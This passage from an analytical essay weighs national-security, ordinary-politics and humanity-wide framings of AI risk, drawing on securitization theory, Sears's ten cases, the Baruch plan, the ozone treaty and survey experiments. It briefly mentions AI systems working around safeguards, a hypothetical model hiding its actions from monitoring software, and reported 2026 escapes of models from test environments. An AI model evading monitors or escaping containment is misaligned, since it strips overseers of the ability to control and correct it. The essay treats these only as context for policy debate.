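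Deudney's argument about borders applies well to AI. A model that escapes from a data centre in Texas can reach a computer in Lagos as easily as one in Dallas, and the people who build a dangerous system are among those it endangers. An American official who thinks only in national terms may therefore watch Chinese developers closely and overlook a careless company in California, much as the Americans in Deudney's example would worry about Brazil's forests and forget their own.

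The difference in intention is much weaker for AI than for climate change. Nobody burns coal to warm the planet, but governments seek AI for the military power it can give them, and criminals seek it for fraud and hacking. Security agencies have a proper role in dealing with both of these uses. Accidents at AI companies are still unintended, so they fit Deudney's argument on this point.

Even so, an AI system that pursues a goal may work out a way around a safeguard, which a flood or an oil spill cannot do. Engineers therefore need some of the methods of security work, such as isolating computers and testing defences against a clever opponent. They can use these methods without assuming there is a foreign enemy, and a civilian inspector can require them.

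Deudney's point about organisations is the hardest to apply to AI. Billions of people cause carbon emissions, but only a small number of companies train the most capable AI models. Those companies are already secretive and centralised, and they depend on expensive, specialised technology, so they look rather like the armed forces that Deudney described. A government could inspect them without asking large numbers of people to change how they work.

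Civilian agencies can also exercise central control. They license nuclear power stations and certify aircraft, both of which can kill many people at once. Once a company releases an AI model, hospitals, banks and schools use it in ways that its developer cannot fully foresee. Managing the risk then requires work across society, as Deudney thought environmental protection did.

His argument is therefore a good reason not to put the Pentagon in charge of accidents and everyday uses of AI, but a much weaker reason to keep security agencies from handling enemy cyberattacks or the theft of a dangerous model.

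### Why securitization theorists prefer ordinary politics

The Copenhagen School's preference for desecuritization (moving an issue back into ordinary debate) rests on a judgement about how governments behave once they declare an emergency. In an interview published by Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Barry Buzan said that Ole Wæver calls security "panic politics". In ordinary politics, an opponent can say that a threat is exaggerated, propose a cheaper remedy or ask who will pay, but during a panic people may treat the same remarks as disloyal. For example, a legislator who asks whether a new data centre should obey pollution rules may be told that China will move ahead in the meantime.

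Treating a risk as a security issue also gives authority to whoever commands the state. Wæver quotes Richard Moss's warning that people who see environmental change as a security threat will want a powerful central agency to repel it like an invasion. Moss thought this would seldom be the most effective response. Wæver adds that officials can easily use security claims to serve themselves, and that security policy protects whatever already exists, whether or not it deserves protection. For instance, a policy of defending America's lead in AI also defends the companies that currently hold it.

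Secrecy makes these effects hard to reverse. Hansen (2012) observes in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that securitization implies a right to keep information from the public. People may then never learn the facts that would have led them to demand a return to normal politics. The public can also miss the start of securitization. According to the Cato Institute's *Green Wars*, American policy came to treat environmental damage as a security threat largely without public debate.

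Suppose a government tester discovers that a popular AI model can hide its actions from the software that monitors it. If the result is kept secret, the hospitals that use the model cannot protect themselves, and legislators do not know they need a new rule. Some findings should stay secret, such as a working recipe for a pathogen. Ordinary politics can make specific exceptions for these, whereas a security agency usually keeps findings secret by default and has to justify each disclosure.

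The theorists feared most that governments might declare a climate emergency and force through drastic emissions cuts by undemocratic means. Oels found no evidence that this had happened. The more likely danger, as von Lucke and colleagues point out, is that linking climate change to security helps to justify larger military budgets.

Desecuritization can also end in neglect, as Floyd found with environmental problems under George W. Bush. Hansen calls this form "silencing" and cites Megan MacKenzie's study of Sierra Leone after the civil war, where women who had fought did not receive the funding and attention that went to male ex-fighters. Anyone who doesn't want security agencies to handle AI needs to name the committee, regulator or court that will handle it instead.

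The theorists do not reject every use of security. Hansen quotes Wæver as accepting that it is sometimes responsible to securitize an issue "in order to block the worst". Wæver gives no formula for recognising such cases, and holds whoever makes the choice responsible for its consequences. Human extinction plausibly counts as the worst. Someone who thinks AI may soon kill everyone can therefore accept the whole theory and still call for emergency measures, but would have to show that those measures reduce the danger and do not merely give the government more power.

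### What a risk approach would require

Olaf Corry's concept of riskification is a way to take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency. It directs precautions at the conditions that make harm possible. Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues cite Corry for the view that governments should focus on mitigating and governing climate change instead of treating it only as a direct threat.

Standards, tests and liability (a legal duty to pay for harm) can address the conditions that make AI risky, including weak testing, poor containment and a market that rewards speed. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages a hospital's computers. A standard might require the hospital to keep the agent away from ventilators and to have a switch that stops it. Independent testers would try to make the agent break those limits before any hospital installed it. If it still shut down a ventilator, the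 company would have to compensate the patient's family, who would not need to prove which engineer had been careless.

Liability for AI works roughly like a carbon tax on emissions, because whoever creates the danger has to pay for it. Wæver notes that Buzan preferred this approach for the environment. Buzan thought that making producers, consumers and tax officials count environmental costs might work better than giving the state emergency powers.

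But liability alone gives companies too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so society should be willing to spend $20 million on a precaution that removes the risk. But if the company has only $10 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $10 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. The problem is worse with extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. For the largest dangers, a risk approach therefore has to rely on rules and tests that apply before release, perhaps with compulsory insurance.

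These measures don't require an enemy, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A standard that only tells a company to be safe leaves that decision to the company.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI developers have taken this decision away from the public. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They say that talk of an arms race with China and of speculative "existential" risks has helped developers lower the safety thresholds for military AI.

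Their model for handling risk properly is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure a danger and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, which he judged comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life.

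Engineers can turn a limit of this kind into a requirement for a particular machine. One common scale has four Safety Integrity Levels. A safety system at level 3, such as an automatic shut-off valve, may fail at most once in 1,000 times when needed. At level 4, it may fail at most once in 10,000.

Khlaaf and West find nothing comparable in AI companies' safety policies. Developers promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but do not define the term or give a probability. The companies also use established terms with different meanings. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Khlaaf and West say that Google DeepMind uses safety cases to set targets, whereas engineers use them to show that a system meets targets that others have already set.

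They also object to treating a general-purpose model's results on puzzles and general tasks as evidence that it is fit for war. Aviation authorities certify a specific design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's success at answering exam questions is weak evidence that it can identify a military target.

Khlaaf and West cite the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate such models. They say the task force chose general tests of capability over established military methods, and that its work led to a new unit for rapid experimentation. By contrast, they note, the Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

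Their most serious examples come from Israel's war in Gaza. Israeli forces used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, although such models were known for poor accuracy in Arabic. Another program used mobile-phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target, so it missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off.

These examples support part of the argument. AI companies use safety terms in ways that engineers in older fields would not accept, and at least one army has relied on systems with serious known flaws. Khlaaf and West also show that advocates of faster adoption cite competition with China.

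They do not show that thresholds fell. They offer no measurements from before and after the arms-race claims became common, and they say themselves that nobody had agreed on a threshold for AI. "Lowered" therefore means lower than in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not establish that the Pentagon relaxed a rule it had previously applied to AI. Stronger evidence would be a system that failed an existing military standard and went into service anyway.

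Khlaaf and West also mostly infer the cause. Israel was fighting a war in Gaza, not racing China, and wartime haste seems a simpler explanation for what its forces did. Commercial interest could explain much of the companies' behaviour too. The evidence against existential-risk claims is even weaker. Khlaaf and West quote JD Vance, who said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. They think he could dismiss safety so easily because AI researchers had reduced the word to speculation about machines. But Vance was rejecting people who worry about AI, and nothing in the paper shows he would have welcomed strict rules under the older definition of safety.

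Starr's career is also a problem for their account. He had helped build the atomic bomb and worked out his limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so a race does not always prevent strict standards. But his limits were for nuclear power, a civilian industry, so the history supports civilian regulation more than it supports trusting armed forces under pressure.

In April 2025, Khlaaf and West treated concern about AI systems acting on their own as speculative. That position is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed, in the summer of 2026, that their models had broken out of test environments. Earlier that year, Anthropic wanted stricter limits on autonomous weapons than the Pentagon did, so developers do not always push the military towards laxer standards. But Congress had passed no law to settle those limits, so a company and a defence secretary were arguing over them,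 which is close to what Khlaaf and West had complained about.

The AI Now Institute wants legislatures, courts and civil society to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and it wants the armed forces to keep their established engineering standards. It presents this as a return to democratic oversight. The armed forces could still use AI, but they would have to show that their systems met limits set by elected representatives.

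### Whether ordinary politics is fast enough

The best reply from supporters of the national-security framing is that ordinary politics has failed to cut emissions. Governments adopted the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and over the next thirty years global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half. At the UN climate conference in November 2022, Secretary-General António Guterres said "we are in the fight of our lives" and losing.

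Ordinary politics is responsible for most of the poor results of climate policy. *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, a student essay from E-International Relations that quotes Deudney, instead blames securitization for making governments guard their national interests. But governments agreed to the Kyoto Protocol's modest limits in 1997, a decade before the Security Council first debated climate change. They had reasons to protect cheap fuel and domestic industry long before anyone called the climate a security threat. The values that Deudney hoped would motivate people did not motivate enough of them.

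Ordinary politics has not been equally slow everywhere. The European Union's net greenhouse-gas emissions were more than a third below their 1990 level by 2023, partly because of carbon prices, product rules and subsidies. The United States also acted effectively against damage to the ozone layer, perhaps because officials treated it as a public health problem, as the political scientist Marc Levy suggests in The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*

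AI may allow much less time, though. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by about 2030. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, most of its measures would not start until the end of 2028. A country that cuts its emissions ten years late still prevents some warming, but a rule that takes effect after an AI system has escaped human control may achieve nothing.

A short deadline also weakens Deudney's warning that urgency fades. Populations kept up enormous efforts for six years during the Second World War, and people might accept strict limits on AI for as long. His warning still applies if AI needs careful control for as long as it exists, because no country can stay in an emergency indefinitely.

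Legislatures can deal with part of the problem by creating powers to act quickly before they are needed. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the aircraft within days. They used existing powers, and no government had to declare that its survival was at stake. The SAFE AI Act would similarly let the commerce secretary order a halt to a dangerous model almost at once.

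Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people before the American regulator grounded the plane. With AI, the first disaster could be too large to learn from, so a regulator would need the authority to stop a system on evidence of danger alone. Companies would dispute such evidence, and the regulator would sometimes be wrong. Courts and published standards could correct some of those mistakes, but they would take time.

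Powers to act quickly are no help if Congress never passes the law that creates them. A president can act sooner by executive order, as Joe Biden did on AI in 2023, but Donald Trump was able to revoke that order on his own. He would have needed a majority in both houses of Congress to repeal a statute.

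## The case for protecting humanity and not the nation

A law that lets the US government halt a dangerous American model does not apply to developers in other countries. Some people who reject the national-security framing therefore think ordinary national politics is not enough either. They want governments to treat AI as a threat to humanity and to take emergency measures together. The fullest theory behind this position comes from Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who finished his doctoral thesis on the subject shortly before his death in March 2023.

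### Threats above the level of the state

Macrosecuritization is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a civilisation, a bloc like "the free world", or humanity. Buzan and Wæver (2009) took up the idea in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* because research on securitization had concentrated on the middle level of world politics, where states and other organised groups treat one another as friends or enemies. Most security claims arise there because such groups easily come to see each other as threats. Someone who speaks for the whole world has more trouble finding an audience, since humanity has no parliament or army to persuade.

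Humanity also lacks a rival. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes Buzan and Wæver's view that a state usually faces a definite outsider, which strengthens its people's sense of belonging together.

A macrosecuritization can limit smaller conflicts. Greece and Turkey were old enemies, but both joined NATO in 1952 because they feared the Soviet Union more than each other. The Cold War limited conflicts only within each of two hostile blocs, so it did not benefit humanity as a whole. People who fear an AI catastrophe hope that this shared danger could limit the rivalry between the United States and China in the same way.

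### Sears's theory and his ten cases

Sears asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers that could end civilisation. There is no world government to declare an emergency and enforce a response, so the task falls to the great powers. He argued that they act only when they agree that the danger exists and that it takes priority over their other concerns.

Political leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger: that a technology endangers everybody, so states must restrain themselves together, or that a rival may gain an advantage, so the state must arm itself. Sears found that leaders usually accept the national account and then fear the rival more than the shared danger. In his theory, the outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each account's advocates have over their government, and what the leaders themselves believe.

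He examined ten attempts to present something as a threat to all of humanity and counted four as at least partial successes. The last column of the table adds what the great powers were asked to give up in each case.

| Case | Outcome | What the great powers had to give up |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1940s | Failure | The bomb, or the plan to build one |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Partial success: a 1968 treaty, though nine states now have the weapons | Little, since five states could keep theirs |
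| Biological weapons | Partial success: a 1972 ban, which the Soviet Union secretly broke | A weapon that the United States had already renounced |
| Nuclear winter | Partial success: added to the pressure for arms cuts in the 1980s | Part of a huge surplus of warheads |
| Ozone hole | Success: a 1987 treaty | One family of industrial chemicals |
| Global warming | Failure: emissions kept rising after the 1992 convention | Cheap fossil fuel |
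| Ban on nuclear weapons | Failure: no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty | Their whole arsenals |
| Climate emergency | Failure: many declarations, few emergency measures | Fossil fuel, and quickly |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure: governments missed their targets for 2020 | Much farming, fishing and logging |
| Artificial intelligence, from 2014 | Failure so far: no binding limits between the great powers | A possible military and economic advantage |

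Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. On that view, nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter, which Sears counts as successes, would be failures, leaving only two successes among the ten cases.

### The Baruch plan

Sears studied in depth the attempt to control atomic energy. In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that the United Nations find a way to stop the destructive use of atomic energy. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up an Atomic Energy Commission.

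In a March 1946 report, a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. They thought inspectors alone would fail, because the same plant can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and an inspector cannot see what its owner intends. Under the proposal, any dangerous plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and other countries would have time to react before it produced a bomb.

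President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). He had added two conditions to the advisers' scheme. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were working.

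The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. A majority that usually sided with Washington would have decided on punishments. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which the United States would take the first risk. Countries would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay.

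On 1 July, during the talks, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission endorsed the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not pass the Security Council without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

All three of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. The balance of power was unstable because the American monopoly was bound to end. The scientists who wanted international control lost influence to officials who wanted to keep the bomb. As for the leaders, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, describes Truman as only half persuaded and finds no sign that Stalin ever considered the idea. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort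 to build a bomb. A better-worded appeal to humanity would probably not have changed his mind.

### Futerman's criticism of *Situational Awareness*

Gideon Futerman used Sears's theory in the summer of 2024 to criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for an American superintelligence project. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to the human species. Aschenbrenner worries most that China or another adversary will steal a crucial model. Futerman concludes that Aschenbrenner presents China as the threat, whereas people who speak for humanity usually present superintelligence itself as the threat.

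Word counts are a crude measure. One reader also objected that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win for everyone's sake. Futerman accepted that this may be Aschenbrenner's motive but thought it would make no difference, because the officials Aschenbrenner hopes to influence would still hear that America must win.

Futerman's more serious complaint is that Aschenbrenner could help bring about the government project he predicts. Such a project is likely only if officials come to believe that the nation's survival depends on it, and *Situational Awareness* tries to convince them of this while calling the project inevitable. Futerman also doubts that the United States would ever use its lead to slow down. Officials who had spent years treating AI as a contest for survival would have to drop that belief just as they were winning, and governments have sometimes kept racing when no rival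 was close.

He thinks AI could be easier than climate change to present as a threat to everyone. Climate change develops over decades and has no quick remedy, whereas governments could order a halt to the most advanced AI development. That halt would directly affect far fewer people than ending fossil fuel use. AI companies have also said publicly that their products might cause human extinction, so they would find it hard to deny the danger later. Campaigners for AI safety have more money and time than the physicists of 1945, most of whom began campaigning only after the Manhattan Project, when they had already lost much of their access. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to disarm first, the issue on which the Baruch plan failed.

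The events of September 2026 support part of this. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, the heads of four leading developers said they would back a coordinated slowdown, which no group of oil companies did for climate change. But Donald Trump responded by talking about China, as Sears would have expected, and his allies called the companies' fears self-serving, which suggests that admitting a danger does little to persuade people who distrust whoever admits it.

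The best reply to Futerman concerns incentives. Aschenbrenner expected any treaty to be unstable because each side would be tempted to race ahead and would fear that the other might do so first. The reader who had defended Aschenbrenner's motives pointed to this argument and complained that Futerman had treated the matter as a choice between two stories. Futerman admitted that he had overlooked the passage, but he still thought both governments might prefer a ban, since a country that expected a rival's superintelligence to cancel out its nuclear weapons might attack before that happened. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, similarly suggests that a shared instinct for self-preservation could make cooperation possible.

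Futerman also points out that governments drafted and negotiated the Baruch plan in about a year, so a short deadline need not rule out a treaty. But they failed to reach an agreement in that time. His argument depends on both governments believing that a race would end badly for them, and an appeal to humanity is only one way to persuade them.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The ozone treaty is the clearest success among Sears's cases. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.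 Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. Poorer countries got more time and financial help. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

Sears attributes the action on ozone loss to the claim that it threatened humanity. Marc Levy gives a simpler explanation, that officials saw an ordinary health hazard. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his 1995 article, Levy regarded ozone loss as one of only two environmental problems that came close to threatening American security directly. But he thought that calling it a security issue would have changed neither the analysis nor the remedy, and might have done harm by drawing the attention of voters and Congress to the cost of acting.

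Levy and Sears both oppose treating such a danger as a matter of national security. They differ over whether governments did anything exceptional, and the evidence favours Levy's view that they did not. American officials argued about skin cancer and the price of substitutes, and they regulated CFCs under the existing Clean Air Act without suspending the normal rules.

The treaty was also a good bargain for the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the agency's figures, the United States would have come out well ahead even if it had acted alone, so the government had reason enough to act for its own citizens. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, also expected to sell the substitutes.

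Climate change is a useful comparison with the ozone hole because scientists described both in similar terms at almost the same time. According to *Second Only to Nuclear War*, a study of how scientists came to present climate change as a security threat, the case they made at a conference in Toronto in 1988 used ideas from the earlier debates over the ozone hole and nuclear winter, and brought to mind the possibility of human extinction. The conference took place nine months after governments had agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Many governments that heard both warnings phased out CFCs, which had cheap substitutes, but went on burning coal and oil, which had no cheap substitutes in 1988.

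A handful of companies could halt AI development, much as a small number of chemical producers stopped making CFCs. But these companies and their governments would be giving up something they value far more than CFCs.

### What ten cases can establish

Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure causes a problem regardless of the evidence. He says failure occurs when someone credible warns of a threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger. Futerman wrote that if national-security claims lead to such failure, they are dangerous by definition. A reader replied that a definition cannot prove facts about the world. Futerman agreed that he had put it badly and called the definition "quite slippery".

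The remaining claim is that governments fail to act because the national account of the danger has won. To test this, a researcher has to use what leaders said and wrote to judge which account won, without considering what governments then did. If the researcher instead infers from an arms race that the national account won, the theory can't be refuted.

Even with careful judgments, ten cases are too few to separate the effect of framing from the effects of rivalry and of what the great powers had to sacrifice. In the table, the great powers gave up little in the four successes and would have given up a great deal in all six failures. A theory based only on these sacrifices would sort the cases as well as Sears's does. The cases are also not independent, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate.

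Rivalry alone could also produce the pattern that Sears found. Two governments that distrust each other will talk about national survival and refuse to sign treaties, even if the talk doesn't cause the refusal. But rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals throughout the Cold War and still signed treaties on nuclear proliferation in 1968, biological weapons in 1972 and ozone in 1987.

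Sears may still be right that framing matters. How much a government thinks it would lose by giving something up depends partly on how it sees the issue, and an official who has learned to see AI as the key to national survival will be more reluctant to give it up. But his cases support only the conclusion that appeals to humanity have succeeded when the great powers had little to lose, which is weaker than what Futerman concludes from them.

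### When national security protects everyone

Sears counts the ban on biological weapons as a success, but it began with national security, which is awkward for his argument. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, three years before the treaty. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain that the United States wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. It already had nuclear weapons, so a cheap alternative was mainly useful to weaker countries.

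They therefore argue that national action can be a step towards international action. A government already has ministries and laws to act at home, and it can negotiate later over what it cannot do alone. If it fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, it can make developers limit what their models reveal about biology, and make suppliers screen orders for DNA. Those rules would make other countries safer too. Even a measure aimed at a rival can have this effect, since security that protects a model's weights from Chinese spies also protects them from terrorists.

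The same concern for the nation could instead lead a government to spend heavily on an AI race, or to bomb a rival's data centre. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the result depends less on what a speaker wants to protect than on what they present as the threat and which measures follow. For example, an official who wants to protect the United States from China has a reason to race, while one who wants to protect it from a pathogen does not.

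This conclusion rests on examples and reasoning. The study's data concern the language of 25 American texts from government bodies, experts and the press, in which the researchers marked passages by theme and counted them. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, military themes made up 10.67% of the marked passages and regulation 3.34%. In Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The counts show that a security commission and a White House writing rules for industry describe AI differently, but not that the description changed what anybody did.

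Most of the expert texts treated humanity as what needed protection, but not all of them called for emergency measures. The researchers read the 2023 statement on extinction as a warning of a direct threat. They contrast it with statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings. Those statements also warned of catastrophe but asked for technical research and prudent international rules. Someone can therefore want to protect humanity and still prefer the risk approach Olaf Corry described.

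Lewis-Jones, writing about nuclear weapons, argues that protecting humanity will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. A war that caused a nuclear winter would destroy the states that nuclear deterrence is supposed to protect. He cites war games of a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, in which three of fifteen runs ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. He wants rivals to seek "common security", meaning security they achieve together instead of against each other.

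An adviser could apply this to AI by telling a president that a system beyond anyone's control would kill Americans along with everybody else. This argument would appeal to the national interest without naming an enemy, which would avoid much of what Futerman objects to in Aschenbrenner. But a president who believes that American engineers can keep control may not accept it.

### Who speaks for humanity

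Hobson and Corry are wary of security claims even when they are made on behalf of humanity rather than a nation. Nobody has been elected to represent humanity, and whoever takes on that role gains some authority to decide what endangers people and what they must accept in return for protection. In the worst case, powerful states would present their own interests as everyone's. Hobson and Corry point out that people have committed violence in the name of civilisation, often against those they dismissed as savages. Speaking of a single endangered humanity also hides large differences in how much people contribute to the danger and how exposed they are to it.

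The 1968 treaty on nuclear proliferation allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others not to acquire them. India refused to sign because it considered this discriminatory, and it later objected on similar grounds to letting the Security Council, where it had no veto, deal with climate change. Sears considers the treaty a partial success. Since his theory leaves decisions to the great powers, a success on AI might look similar, with the United States and China forbidding everyone else to build superintelligence while they continued their own projects.

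The measures may also have no natural limit. A war ends when one side gives up, but a possible danger to humanity can come from anyone at any time. Hobson and Corry give the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which constant surveillance of the whole world is the remedy for technologies that let small groups destroy civilisation. They suspect that the language of security encourages such ideas. That language took its present form in national-security institutions from about 1940, and people who apply it to the whole planet may also bring with it the wish for a sovereign with emergency powers.

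How far this applies to AI depends partly on hardware. As long as the most capable models need enormous data centres, inspectors could enforce a ban by watching a limited number of sites and the chip factories. If a laptop were enough to build a dangerous model, enforcement would look much more like what Bostrom described. Neither case means that people would be safer if each country protected only itself. But small countries have good reason to ask to help draft the rules before they accept a ban in humanity's name.

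### How dangerous technology becomes permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* builds on Sears but puts more weight on incentives. It is about how countries come to adopt a technology that threatens their existence, and why they then keep it. Timing is part of the explanation. When the atomic bomb was new, governments could have given it up fairly easily, but they did not agree on how dangerous it was. By the time they agreed, their armed forces and alliances depended on it. Scholars of technology call this problem the Collingridge dilemma.

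Nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, but if deterrence ever fails, the resulting war would be far worse. If the chance of failure were 1% a year (an invented number), the total risk would be about 8% over a president's eight years in office and about 63% over a century. Present leaders and citizens get most of the benefit and pass most of the risk on to later generations, each of which then faces the same choice.

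Public belief in the danger has not been enough to change this. In surveys, many Americans and Russians said a nuclear war might well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Some saw it as a problem for the distant future, and others felt they could do nothing about it. People can therefore accept that a threat to survival exists and still not put it first, so a warning on behalf of humanity may not be enough.

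AI may follow the same course. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung doubt that there will be a moment when engineers learn to control superintelligence and the danger passes, though many people expect one. They expect long and untidy work, closer to curing all disease than to curing polio. In that case, each step could look safe enough to take. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money, except that the top one kills everybody, and nobody knows where the top is. If each new model carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, a company could reassure itself each time that it had a 98% chance of avoiding one, but after 35 models a catastrophe would be more likely than not.

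If the comparison with the bomb holds, governments would find it easiest to agree on limits before anyone relies on the technology. That time has largely passed for today's AI, since businesses use it widely and the Pentagon has agreed to run eight companies' systems on its classified networks. Nobody yet depends on superintelligence, so governments could still forbid it without taking away anything people already have. But they would have to act on weaker evidence than they will have once somebody has built it.

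## Does a security framing persuade the people it is meant to reach?

Sherri Goodman and her allies expected the national-security framing to win over American conservatives who ignored other appeals about climate change. Researchers have tested this with survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different short texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, researchers can attribute a large enough difference in their answers to the texts.

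In these experiments, security messages have sometimes convinced people that climate change affects national security. They have rarely increased support for climate policy, and some have annoyed the sceptics they were supposed to win over.

### Anger among the doubtful

Myers and colleagues ran an early test in December 2010 with a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans. They sorted people into six groups by their existing views on climate change, from "alarmed" to "dismissive". Each person read one of three similarly structured news articles of about 610 words, which stressed either the environment, public health or national security. Readers then clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful or angry.

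Overall, the security article drew the most anger and the least hope, while the health article did the opposite. The doubtful and the dismissive, who made up 31% of the sample and leaned conservative, reacted most angrily to the security article. They were angriest at two sentences, one reporting that the Pentagon's defence review considered global warming a key national-security issue and the other describing limiting warming as a "win-win".

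We can't tell from a click whom a reader is angry with. The alarmed also reacted angrily to the security article, perhaps because of the harm it described. Myers and colleagues suggested that the sceptics resented an attempt to use a value they cared about to promote a cause they rejected. Another possibility was that they did not find the claims credible from that source, in which case a different messenger might do better.

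### Generals, soldiers and party leaders

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, tested whether an appeal's effect depends on who delivers it. In July 2018 they recruited 1,850 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each a short appeal for renewable energy and lower emissions. One version warned of migration and of conflicts over land and water that could lead to war. The other warned of coastal floods, droughts and wildfires. Each version came from one of five sources: military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, climate scientists or an unnamed group. This made ten groups of about 185 people.

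Readers rated climate change a greater threat to national security when the security warning came from military leaders than when it came from an unnamed group, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. Their support for laws promoting renewable energy rose by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. When the warning came from Republican leaders, support for the laws rose by 0.25 points and belief that climate change is a hoax fell by 0.42. Support for the laws was 0.31 points lower when the warning came from climate scientists than when it came from the unnamed group.

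These results are less certain than they look. Bolsen and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction. Chance alone would produce a rise of at least 0.23 points 4% of the time. The more common two-tailed test would double that figure to 8%, above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. The researchers also made 56 comparisons of this kind in the full sample, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

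The study compared each named source with an unnamed group giving the same message. This measures the messenger's effect, but not whether the security message is more persuasive than the environmental one. The figures for Republicans allow a rough comparison of the two messages, which the table makes by adding each source's effect to the average score of Republicans who saw no named source.

| Message and source | "Climate change threatens national security" (1–5) | Support for renewable-energy laws (1–7) | "Climate change is a hoax" (1–7) |
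|---|---|---|---|
| Security, unnamed group | 2.09 | 4.55 | 4.07 |
| Security, military leaders | 2.56 | 4.68 | 3.46 |
| Security, Republican leaders | 2.31 | 4.73 | 3.56 |
| Environment, unnamed group | 2.48 | 4.76 | 3.52 |
| Environment, military leaders | 2.61 | 4.92 | 4.06 |
| Environment, Republican leaders | 2.66 | 5.27 | 3.36 |

When the messages had no named source, Republicans responded less favorably to the security message than to the environmental one on all three questions. Attributing the security message to military leaders raised it only to about the level of the unattributed environmental message. Support for the laws was highest when the environmental message came from Republican leaders. Each row represents fewer than 60 Republicans on average, so chance could explain many of these gaps. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the security framing itself persuaded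 Republicans.

The most encouraging result for supporters of the framing comes from *A call to arms for climate change* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021). In May 2019, 1,702 American adults read either one of four invented opinion articles or, for comparison, a short history of baseball. Each article was about either the environment or national security, and its stated author was either a climate scientist writing in *Scientific American* or a soldier with ten years in the Army writing in *The Military Times*.

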